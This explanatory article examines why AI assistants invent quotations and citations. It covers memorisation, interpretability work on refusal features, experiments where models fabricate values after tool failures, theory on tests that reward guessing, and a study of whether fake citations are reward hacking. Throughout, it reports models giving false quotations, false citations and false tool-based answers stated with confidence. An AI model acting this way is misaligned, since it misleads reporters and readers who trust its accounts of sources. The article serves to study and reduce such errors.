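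All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed, as did all 682 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's and 97.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's 960. Some smaller models did much worse, with pass rates of 69.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 (783 quotations) and 66.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini (450). The strongest models' results are the most encouraging so far, because they show that a strong model with the right text and a clear instruction can quote almost perfectly. The test was also close to a best case, as the researchers acknowledge. They had generated the questions from the guidelines, so the answers were there to find. A guideline is also a single edited text, whereas a politician's remark may exist in a video, a rough transcript and several news reports that disagree.

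An exact quotation can still fail to support the claim it accompanies, so a reporter who confirms the wording has not yet confirmed the claim. Claude Opus 5, for example, advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy and attached a genuine quotation that recommends aspirin but gives no starting date. The model's quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent of its claims. For most of the other claims, the missing support was elsewhere in the sections it had read.

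### Why the figures cannot be compared directly

| Test | Task | Access to the source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | Answer a news question | Web search, with BBC blocks lifted | Faulty quotations divided by answers containing quotations | 13% |
| BBC and EBU, May–June 2025 | Answer a news question | Web search, with broadcasters' blocks lifted | Answers with a significant quotation issue | 12% |
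| CJR, February 2025 | Identify the article behind an excerpt | Web search, with some publishers blocking it | Wrong identifications | Over 60% |
| Berman and colleagues, April 2026 | Name the author of a quotation | None | Authors not correctly named | 73% and 77% for GPT-5.1 |
| *Verifiable by Construction*, September 2026 | Support medical answers with quotations | Text supplied | Quotations that fail to match | 0% to 34% |

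These tasks all differ somewhat from what a reporter asks for. The broadcasters asked ordinary questions such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", and the assistants included quotations without being asked for them. Asking for five good quotations from a speech is probably riskier.

Measured error rates can depend as much on the choice of models as on the task. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), the share of accurate references ranged from 10.2 per cent for the worst model to 98.4 per cent for the best, so an average would mostly reflect which models were included. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) lists earlier published rates of fabricated citations: 55 per cent for GPT-3.5, 18 per cent for GPT-4 and 17 to 33 per cent for commercial legal research tools.

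The broadcasters lifted their blocks, so the assistants could reach pages that are often closed to them, and results could well be worse in everyday use. But the larger study used free products, and a reporter working with a stronger model and the full text might get much better results.

The most misleading comparisons come from differing definitions. According to *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), a 2015 review of medical papers, all written by people, found a major "quotation error" rate of 11.9 per cent. In that review, a quotation error means that the cited paper doesn't support the author's statement, whether or not the statement includes a direct quotation. The rate is almost identical to the broadcasters' 12 per cent, but it doesn't show that AI misquotes people no more often than doctors do.

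### What an error rate means for an article

No study gives the chance that a particular quotation in a reporter's notes is wrong, but suppose for illustration that it is 5 per cent. If an article uses eight unchecked quotations that an assistant supplied, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it would still be about 8 per cent.

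Errors are probably not independent. An assistant that cannot open a page may invent every quotation it attributes to that page, and Vandermeersch's dozens of false quotations appeared in 15 of his 53 posts. In the extreme case, an article's eight quotations are either all correct or all false. The chance of a faulty article then drops to 5 per cent, but each faulty article contains eight false quotations. The average is 0.4 false quotations per article whether or not errors are independent.

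Spot checks are good at catching clustered errors but often miss isolated ones. If only one of eight quotations is false, a reporter who checks two at random has a one-in-four chance of finding it.

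## How a language model produces a quotation that nobody said

An AI research assistant can produce a false quotation in several ways, as the competing explanations of the Ars Technica error suggest, and the results look much the same. Sometimes the error starts with what the model retained from training. In other cases, the model never received the source, or received it but the original wording was lost in a later summary or edit.

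### Memory for wording and memory for gist

A model retains the exact words of some of its training texts and only the gist of most others, depending largely on how often a text is repeated. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) grouped passages by how often they appeared in the training data, from 2 to 900 times, and measured the share of each group that models could reproduce. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times, and each tenfold increase in the number of copies raised the share by about the same amount. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a finding that models generate a passage that appears ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once.

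A language model seldom learns a passage word for word from seeing it once. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that this is extremely unlikely for an arbitrary passage in ordinary training if the model has fewer than 6.9 billion weights. Today's leading models are far larger and probably retain more. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that models could recite some passages they had seen only a few times, many of them legal or liturgical. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how researchers reconstructed a heavily memorised book by giving a model one short piece of it and letting the model continue.

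A model has a good chance of retaining a politician's most famous line, which may appear in thousands of articles, but is less likely to retain a remark to a committee, which may appear in only two. The politician's opinions appear in hundreds of articles, in nearly as many wordings, and this variety seems to help a model learn the opinions without learning the politician's exact words.

For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented events so that no model could have already been trained on them. They described the events in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents, which they added to the training text of several small models. The models got better at multiple-choice questions about the events well before the strongest of them could recite the documents. When trained on structured lists of facts instead, the model memorised most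 of the lists but improved least on the questions. Memorising a text and learning the facts in it are therefore partly separate processes.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the models improved almost as much on questions about invented events that had been left out of training. They could not tell how much of the improvement came from facts and how much from the general manner of the documents. A model trained on a lot of text by and about a politician may have learned the politician's manner of speaking as well as their views, and the manner is enough to produce a convincing sentence.

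Developers can also deliberately weaken a model's memory for wording, usually because of copyright. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained a model to prefer paraphrases to passages it had memorised. They then asked it for the openings of public-domain books and poems. The share of answers that substantially matched the original fell from 28 to 5.5 per cent, while the model's score for knowledge and reasoning dropped only from 73.9 to 70.9. In a variant that let the developer switch copying back on, the share of matching answers was 27.5 per cent, so at least that variant still had the words in its weights. Another approach prevents the memory from forming. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model trained with selected tokens left out of the training signal. The model could not recite long passages from books however often it had seen them. Short famous lines may survive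 such training better than long passages.

When an assistant quotes from memory, the user sees a name, a sentence and perhaps an occasion, whether the model has retained the exact words or only the gist. The assistant is not drawing on a document that the user could inspect. Asking again in a new conversation sometimes helps, because the wording is more likely to change if the model is making up the quotation. This test is weak, because a model can also repeat the same false quotation.

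### What follows an opening quotation mark

Suppose a language model has to continue a text that ends with the words "Ellen Marsh said" and an opening quotation mark. In the articles it trained on, the text after such a mark is nearly always a fluent sentence about the article's subject, in the style of the person named, and almost never a statement that the writer could not find out what that person said.

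*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such a forced guess. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual format of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The name was obscure, but the sentence needed a sport to complete it, and the model continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game.

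Quotation marks make it harder for a model to express uncertainty. It can qualify an uncertain fact with "probably" or "reportedly", but inside a quotation those words would be read as the speaker's own. Any doubt has to appear outside the quotation, and a request for "three quotations on the budget" leaves little room for that.

The resulting sentences can be more convincing than real speech. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, had ChatGPT answer questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* in the character of the politicians, journalists and others who had appeared on it. They asked 948 people in Britain to rate these answers and the real ones. The participants found the imitations more coherent, more relevant and somewhat more authentic. The difference in authenticity was moderate when they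 saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both together.

Participants rated about half of the imitations as dissimilar in content to the real answers and only a third as similar, but the dissimilar ones seemed no less authentic. This suggests that an editor can't reliably judge a quotation by whether it sounds like the speaker. The experiment used an old model and members of the public, though, and an editor who has covered a politician for years might do better.

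Herbold and colleagues found that the real speakers said "I think" and similar phrases far more often, while the imitations used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and repeated more words from the question. A quotation that neatly answers the reporter's question in the reporter's own terms therefore deserves a second look. But polished politicians also speak this way, and the participants did not rate the imitations lower for it. Vandermeersch called such quotations "irresistible", perhaps partly because they lack the hesitation and digression of live speech.

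### Familiar names

A model can decline to give a quotation, since post-training teaches it to say when it cannot answer. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a simplified copy of the model, they traced the connections between features, which are patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. They then strengthened or weakened some features in the original model to see whether its answers changed.

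When researchers asked the model in a normal conversation which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features caused this response. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. The name Michael Jordan instead activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.

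A model can fabricate an answer when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, the model declined to name a paper. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

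If quotations work the same way, well-known speakers are at particular risk of having quotations invented for them. A party leader's name would suppress the "can't answer" response even when the model has no record of what the leader said last Tuesday. This would fit the cases of Poilievre and Kara Swisher, but nobody has traced what happened inside the tools involved, so the cause is unknown. If an assistant declines to quote an obscure councillor but readily quotes a prime minister, a user might infer that it has a record of what the prime minister said, but the difference could come from the names alone.

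Models are also more likely to quote a famous person's best-known lines correctly, because they are more likely to have memorised them. Fabrication is probably most likely when the quotation is an unremarkable comment by a familiar person. This is an inference, because Lindsey and colleagues studied sports and papers, not quotations. They also report that they had to push the features much harder than normal to change the answers, and that activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Michael Jordan question. Their method gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

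Later work suggests that the mechanism varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026), Kazei put 784 questions to small models and compared their wrong answers with their refusals. Qwen3-1.7B answered by default, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default. Qwen declined 147 times, always on questions about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5 per cent of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training.

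A model like Qwen3-1.7B has no default refusal for a familiar name to suppress, so an unfamiliar name may give little protection against an invented quotation. Kazei also pushed the model's internal state away from the words that usually open a refusal. At the strongest setting, 77 per cent of the refusals became wrong answers. The first word of an answer strongly affects what follows, and an answer that begins with the heading "Key quotes" is already on course to supply quotations rather than refuse.

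Asking the assistant how sure it is does not reliably expose the error. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which four families of models rated their confidence in their answers. The ratings were higher for invented answers than for correct ones. A user who was given one of each and chose the answer with the higher rating would have been right only about a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

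### When the source is missing or incomplete

A web search solves the problem of memory if the right text reaches the model, but often only part of it does. A paywalled newspaper may send only the first paragraph and a subscription form. A search result may cut off a quotation halfway through. A long transcript may exceed the limit of the software that fetches it, so the model receives a question without the speaker's answer.

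Two recent experiments suggest that a language model is much less likely to make up an answer when a tool reports its failure than when the failure is hidden. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up exact values, such as a bank balance, with tools that always failed. Under the researchers' standard instructions, the model never gave a false answer when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned something unusable, the model answered dishonestly 45.3 per cent of the time if "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, and 8.1 per cent of the time if the result was empty.

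Not all of these were inventions. Sethi and colleagues also counted answers that repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, and refusals that gave a false reason. A reporter would notice a quotation that consisted of the word "redacted". However, the model almost never expressed doubt about the values it supplied, and only one of 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four models longer tasks involving files, databases and a web server, and made one of the tools fail. When the tool denied access, the models reported the failure in 78.1 per cent of runs and gave a false answer in 15.3 per cent. When the tool returned only part of the data with no sign of a problem, they gave a false answer in 38.3 per cent. In one run, a model received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue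 of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the model accepts the damaged data without trying again.

The two experiments' results seem to conflict on cut-off text, which caused false answers in only 3.5 per cent of cases in the first. This is probably because Sethi and colleagues cut the text before the value, leaving an obvious gap, whereas Kaynar and colleagues returned partial data that looked complete. By analogy, an assistant that receives a page with no quotation in it may say so, but one that receives an article's opening paragraph, with the speaker's name and a paraphrase of her position, has enough to invent a believable quotation. Neither experiment tested news pages, so the percentages do not carry over to them.

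A model may also keep habits it learned with a search tool when it no longer has the tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of three families of models on research-level mathematics without internet access. The newer versions cited far more, and the number of fake references per answer rose in all four comparisons, although the share of references that were fake rose clearly in only two. The researchers conjecture that the models had learned to cite what they retrieved, and kept producing references when they could retrieve nothing. A model that has learned to support its answers with quotations from web pages could likewise keep producing quotations when the pages don't load.

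The user typically sees a quotation with a link, and the link often works because the assistant had the address even though it did not have the full text. Some products list the pages they opened, but a page can appear in the list even if it returned only a cookie notice. The best evidence of what the model received from a page is the text that the tool returned. If the quotation is not in that text, the model did not get the words from that page. Most users never see this text, and a reporter who follows the link may meet the same paywall that stopped the assistant.

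### When a summary turns back into speech

In other cases the model receives the source intact, but a summary then replaces the speaker's exact words with a third-person account. If someone later needs a quotation, the writer or the assistant has only that account, and can change it to the first person and put quotation marks around it.

Repeated processing makes the loss worse. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that when models translated a text into another language and back many times, errors built up as each output became the next input. Stricter instructions reduced these errors, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of the next word.

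Models can make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it, and this problem seems to persist at a lower temperature. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models paraphrased medical text repeatedly, a growing share of the results sounded more certain than the original. In a quotation, such a change can turn a politician's statement that something may happen into a promise that it will.

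Assistants that keep notes between conversations may not keep the original wording, and the user may not know this. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared systems that store notes extracted from long conversations with systems that store the original wording. The systems that kept the wording answered later questions more accurately. The researchers also tested the effect of randomly deleting words from the stored text. One model's accuracy fell from 43.5 to 8.4 per cent when only a fifth of the text remained. A reporter who returns to a project after a month and asks for "that quote from the mayor" may be asking a system that has kept only a note about it.

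In a hypothetical example of how these steps combine, a reporter asks an assistant to summarise the transcript of a council meeting, types brief notes from the summary, and the next day asks the assistant to turn them into a draft with quotations.

| Stage | Text | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ellen Marsh at the meeting | "I think we may have to look at the night buses again if the grant doesn't come through, but nobody has decided to cut anything." | |
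| The assistant's summary | Marsh warned that the city may cut night buses if it does not receive the grant. | "Look at" has become "cut", and her statement that nobody has decided anything is missing. |
| The reporter's note | Marsh: no grant, no night buses. | "May" is missing, so a possibility has become a certainty. |
| The assistant's draft | "Without this grant, the night buses will go," Marsh said. "We cannot keep running services we cannot afford." | The note has become direct speech, and the second sentence gives an argument that she never made. |

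No single step looks outrageous. The summary is a little too strong, the note is ordinary shorthand, and the draft does what the reporter asked. The second sentence of the false quotation appears because mayors who cut services usually say something like it. The false quotation and the real remark share at most three consecutive words, "the night buses". Removing the quotation marks would not fix the error, because Marsh did not say that the buses would go.

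The quotation matches the reporter's notes, so checking it against them will only confirm the mistake. The one clue is that nothing in the notes is in quotation marks. A writer who marks exact words consistently could notice that a quotation in the draft is not marked as one in the notes. That clue disappears if the assistant puts quotation marks in the summary itself, as the Times's tool did, or if the writer mistakes a paraphrase for exact words when making the notes, as Edwards did.

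### When editing rewrites a real quotation

The last route starts with a correct quotation in the writer's own draft. When the writer asks the assistant to tighten a chapter or improve its flow, the model usually writes the whole passage again, including the quotations.

Real speech is full of false starts, repetition and phrases like "I think", which editing normally removes. If Marsh's remark about the night buses were in the draft, the model might return "We may have to review night bus services if the grant falls through". This reads better than her own words and is close to her meaning, but it omits her statement that nobody has decided to cut anything. A second round of editing might remove "may". Rosenbaum blames this kind of editing for some of the errors in his book.

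Telling a language model to leave quotations alone should reduce the risk that it alters them, but cannot rule it out. The user sees a smoother chapter with every speaker, footnote and quotation mark still in place. A footnote can make an altered quotation look more reliable than it is, because it still points to the right page of the right book.

This route leaves the best trace because the writer had the right words before the edit. If the writer has kept the earlier draft, software that compares the two drafts will show each changed word, but the writer still has to look at the changes inside quotation marks. A few altered words would be easy to miss in a manuscript as heavily edited as Rosenbaum's. The comparison shows only that a quotation has changed, so the writer has to go back to the book or the recording to find out whether the earlier draft was already wrong.

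## Why training and requests for sources increase fabrication

When a model does not have a speaker's words, whether it reports that it has none or makes some up depends largely on what its training rewarded and partly on how the user worded the request. Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that learning to predict text makes some invention unavoidable at first, and that later training fails to remove it because most tests reward guessing. In a separate experiment from November 2026, asking for citations more than doubled the share of answers containing a fabricated citation.

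### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess.

Their argument starts with text prediction and makes the favorable assumption that the training text contains no errors. A model trained this way learns to match how often things occur in the text. If a certain kind of question, such as when someone's birthday is, usually has an answer in the text, the model will usually give one too, even for people whose birthdays it never saw. Its guesses about those birthdays will be wrong about 364 times in 365.

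Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once. If many birthdays turn up only once in a large body of text, many others probably just missed being in it. So if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from text prediction to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had proved an earlier version of this floor. The 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It shows that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

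error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, is miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text. With a million examples, the third term is about 0.12, which lowers a 20 per cent floor by more than half. With a billion, it is about 0.005, and the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is about 19 per cent.

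A remark that appears only once in the training text, like a birthday that appears only once, suggests that many others are missing from it. A quotation can also be wrong in far more ways than the 364 wrong dates for a birthday, so a guess at the exact words will nearly always fail. But the theorem covers facts with no pattern, and a politician's opinions have plenty of patterns, so the minimum error rate applies much more to a quotation's wording than to its gist.

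*Innovation* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the 2023 proof. One assumption is that, given the training text, unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true, though a weaker version allows some variation. This fits quotations imperfectly, since some invented sentences are much more plausible than others. One form of the bound also becomes meaningless if the training text is too large relative to the number of plausible statements the text leaves out. This matters less for quotations, because the number of sentences a person might say is enormous.

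This minimum error rate applies only while a model remains calibrated. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never make these errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Post-training can teach them to abstain, and it does reduce some kinds of error. The rest of the argument is an attempt to explain why it doesn't reduce errors further.

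### When a guess pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, and a model with any chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains invented material.

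They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and setting the penalty to match. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when its expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t and rearranging gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the stated threshold, t.

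| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at confidence 0.3 | Expected score at confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

A model that is 30 per cent sure of a quotation gains 0.3 points on average by supplying it under plain grading, and loses 6 when t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, apparently a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

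*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is a later version of the argument and includes an experiment on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model received 4,326 short factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the question. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by answering nothing.

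The same experiment shows how grading on accuracy alone can discourage a remedy. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. When the questions did not mention scoring, this reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Kalai and colleagues report that on the same set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

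Popular tests reward guessing, but this evidence doesn't establish how much of the fabrication in everyday use comes from those tests. The proposed link is that developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by test scores. That is plausible, and three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, so they should know how developers make these choices, but the paper does not measure the effect. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. If a search returns only a paywall notice, plain grading still favours giving an answer over admitting that the page wouldn't open.

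### Graders who do not check

The scoring rule above assumes that the grader knows which answers are wrong. Finding out whether a quotation is genuine takes time, because somebody has to open the source and look for the words.

Suppose a grader checks one quotation in ten and gives full credit for the rest. Under plain grading, a quotation with a 0.3 chance of being genuine earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 points on average, nearly as much as one that is certain to be genuine. Because checks are rare, even a penalty of 9 points for every false quotation the grader catches only lowers the average to 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.1 × 9) = 0.3, which is still better than abstaining.

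There is some evidence that people who compare answers give credit for sources they have not checked. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' choices between answers from models with web search and found that users tended to prefer answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported the claim beside them (0.27 compared with 0.29 on the study's statistical scale). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

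Experts may judge citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers with access to the cited sources chose between answers to scientific questions. The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but contained fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 3.5 percentage points, after allowing for its length and content. The effects were small, and the analysis doesn't show whether the researchers opened the sources.

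Developers often use language models instead of people to judge answers, and Hou and colleagues tested four such models on the same answers. None could look anything up. Skywork, a model built for grading, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations, while two others showed no significant preference. So training might reward extra citations, ignore them or punish them, depending on which person or model does the grading.

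### An experiment with 900 questions

The most direct test so far is Zain Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, from November 2026. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and planned analysis before questioning any model, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, with 300 in each field. In each field, a third concern well-known papers or cases, a third concern real but little-cited ones, and a third have no correct source, so any citation offered in reply is false. Naboulsi checked the invented items against databases to make sure they didn't match anything real.

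The models were twelve checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of training, from three model families: OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, Tülu 3 with 8 billion, and Tülu 3 with 70 billion. Each family had a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions. The first was trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second also on comparisons between answers (preference training), and the third was the finished release.

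Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts:

- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format;
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, and no mention of sources;
- the question with an instruction to say so plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, because uncertainty was better than a wrong citation.

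This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software searched research and legal databases for each citation, and a language model with web search checked those that were not confirmed there. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation, so answers with no citations counted as not fabricated.

### What happened when the prompt asked for citations

Asking the post-trained models for citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34 to 74 per cent. Asking for a longer answer raised it only to 45 per cent. Length therefore explains some of the increase, but most of it depends on the request for citations. The two prompts produced citations in about the same proportion of answers, but the models gave about 1.5 citations per answer when asked for citations and about 1 when asked for a longer answer.

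The base models' fabrication rate, by contrast, fell from 9 per cent to below 1 per cent when the prompt asked for citations. Base models often ignore instructions and rarely cite anything, so this drop is not evidence of honesty. The OLMo base model gave a citation in only 5 per cent of its answers.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints and repeated the analysis on all fifteen. Among post-trained models, the rate still rose when the prompt asked for citations, from 35 to 75 per cent, almost the same result as before. The fall among base models nearly vanished because the one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, rose from 48 to 72 per cent. That makes the fall a less secure finding than the rise among post-trained models. Naboulsi does not know why Qwen2.5-72B responded like a post-trained model.

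The rates also varied with the type of question. The figures below combine base and post-trained models, so they are lower than those for post-trained models alone.

| Type of question | Question alone | Citations requested | Longer answer requested | Uncertainty invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known source exists | 16% | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| Little-cited source exists | 29% | 51% | 30% | 8% |
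| No source exists | 55% | 61% | 68% | 14% |

The request for citations increased fabrication most where a famous source was available. This may be because the prompt required at least two citations, so a model could cite the well-known paper and then invent another. The experiment did not test a request for a single citation, so it can't separate the effect of asking for sources from the effect of asking for a certain number of them.

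Inviting the models to admit uncertainty reduced fabrication for every type of question, and most sharply for questions with no correct source. It also cut the share of answers that cited anything from 68 to 32 per cent, so it may have removed some genuine sources too. The effect varied a lot between models, but adding one sentence made a large difference without any retraining. A reporter could add a similar sentence to a request for quotations, although the experiment doesn't show how well it would work there.

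Part of the increase after a request for citations comes from counting answers that contain any false citation, since answers with more citations are more likely to contain one. If each citation has a 40 per cent chance of being false, an answer with two has a 64 per cent chance of containing a false one. In the analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the citation prompt multiplied the odds of fabrication 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. After adjusting for the number of citations, this ratio fell to 2.28. The adjustment is rough, because the prompt causes the extra citations, but it suggests that the number of citations accounts for much of the effect.

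The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between prompts. When Naboulsi checked 60 citations that the judging model had labelled fabricated, 12 turned out to be real, and nobody else repeated the hand checks. The judging model also became stricter partway through the work, for unknown reasons. The original plan was to trust every citation that the databases confirmed, but 8 out of a sample of 20 proved false, so Naboulsi had thousands of them judged again. Without that correction, the differences are in the same direction but smaller. The rise is from 32 to 57 per cent instead of from 34 to 74, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length is 13 points instead of 28.

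### Reward hacking or following instructions

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure was supposed to capture. If graders favour answers that look well sourced but do not check the sources, a model could learn that false citations score as well as real ones. Naboulsi's results fit this account in several ways, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that has learned to supply two citations on request may therefore do so without having two real ones, even if no grader ever rewarded a false citation.

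To separate the effects of incentives from those of ignorance, Naboulsi compared the types of question. A model is unlikely to recall a little-cited paper and can't recall one that doesn't exist, so a lack of knowledge should affect its answers to both in much the same way. Naboulsi predicted that, if reward hacking was responsible, fabrication would rise fastest over the course of training on questions about little-cited sources. Instead, with twelve checkpoints it rose about as steeply as for well-known sources, and with fifteen it rose, if anything, slightly less steeply. The first analysis had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and the second an 83 per cent chance, so they could have missed a real effect, but the second result was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

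This failure makes reward hacking a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. A grader that only counted citations would reward them equally on every type of question, which might produce the even rise that Naboulsi found. But this explanation came after the result, and instruction-following would explain the even rise just as well.

The timing of the increase is also awkward for reward hacking. These are the shares of answers with a fabricated citation at each stage, with all four prompts combined:

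| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |

In each family, 60 to 68 per cent of the total rise in fabrication had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model was imitating examples and no grader was scoring its answers. Reward hacking could affect this stage only indirectly, for instance if somebody had chosen the examples because they looked well sourced. Preference training added another 12 to 16 points, and a reward could have contributed to that increase. But citations per answer also rose by about half or more during preference training, so the extra fabrication may have come from citing more rather than citing less carefully.

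Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would favour the models that fabricate more. He trained a simple preference model on the surface features of citations: their number, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors and journals looked plausible. The model had no information about whether the sources existed. Given pairs of answers from the OLMo base model and the finished release, it preferred the finished release 86 per cent of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference therefore depended on the number of citations, and their plausible appearance made almost no difference. This shows that such a grader would reward fabrication, but not that any developer used one like it.

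Instruction-following seems the simpler explanation for most of the rise. It explains both the jump during supervised fine-tuning and the success of the prompt that invited uncertainty, since a model that follows instructions will give fewer citations when told to be careful. Reward hacking could also explain the prompt's success, but only if training had rewarded caution on request.

The two explanations overlap in practice. If a grader gives credit for two citations because the user asked for two, and never looks them up, the model is rewarded for following the request even when it invents the sources. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in whether the grader checks that the sources exist. Naboulsi compared models that others had already trained, so the study can't show that a reward caused the fabrication.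 Naboulsi's own conclusion about reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

### Internal signs of a fabricated citation

A model's internal activity might differ between when it fabricates a citation and when it gives a real one. Naboulsi tested this on the smaller Tülu model with probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect a property from a model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fabricated citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

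A probe trained on the model's own real and fabricated citations scored 0.886 on citations from questions outside its training data. A similar probe for a rough measure of difficulty scored only 0.522, so the first probe wasn't just detecting hard questions. A probe trained to separate true from false statements in general scored 0.947 on that task but only 0.434 on citations, no better than chance.

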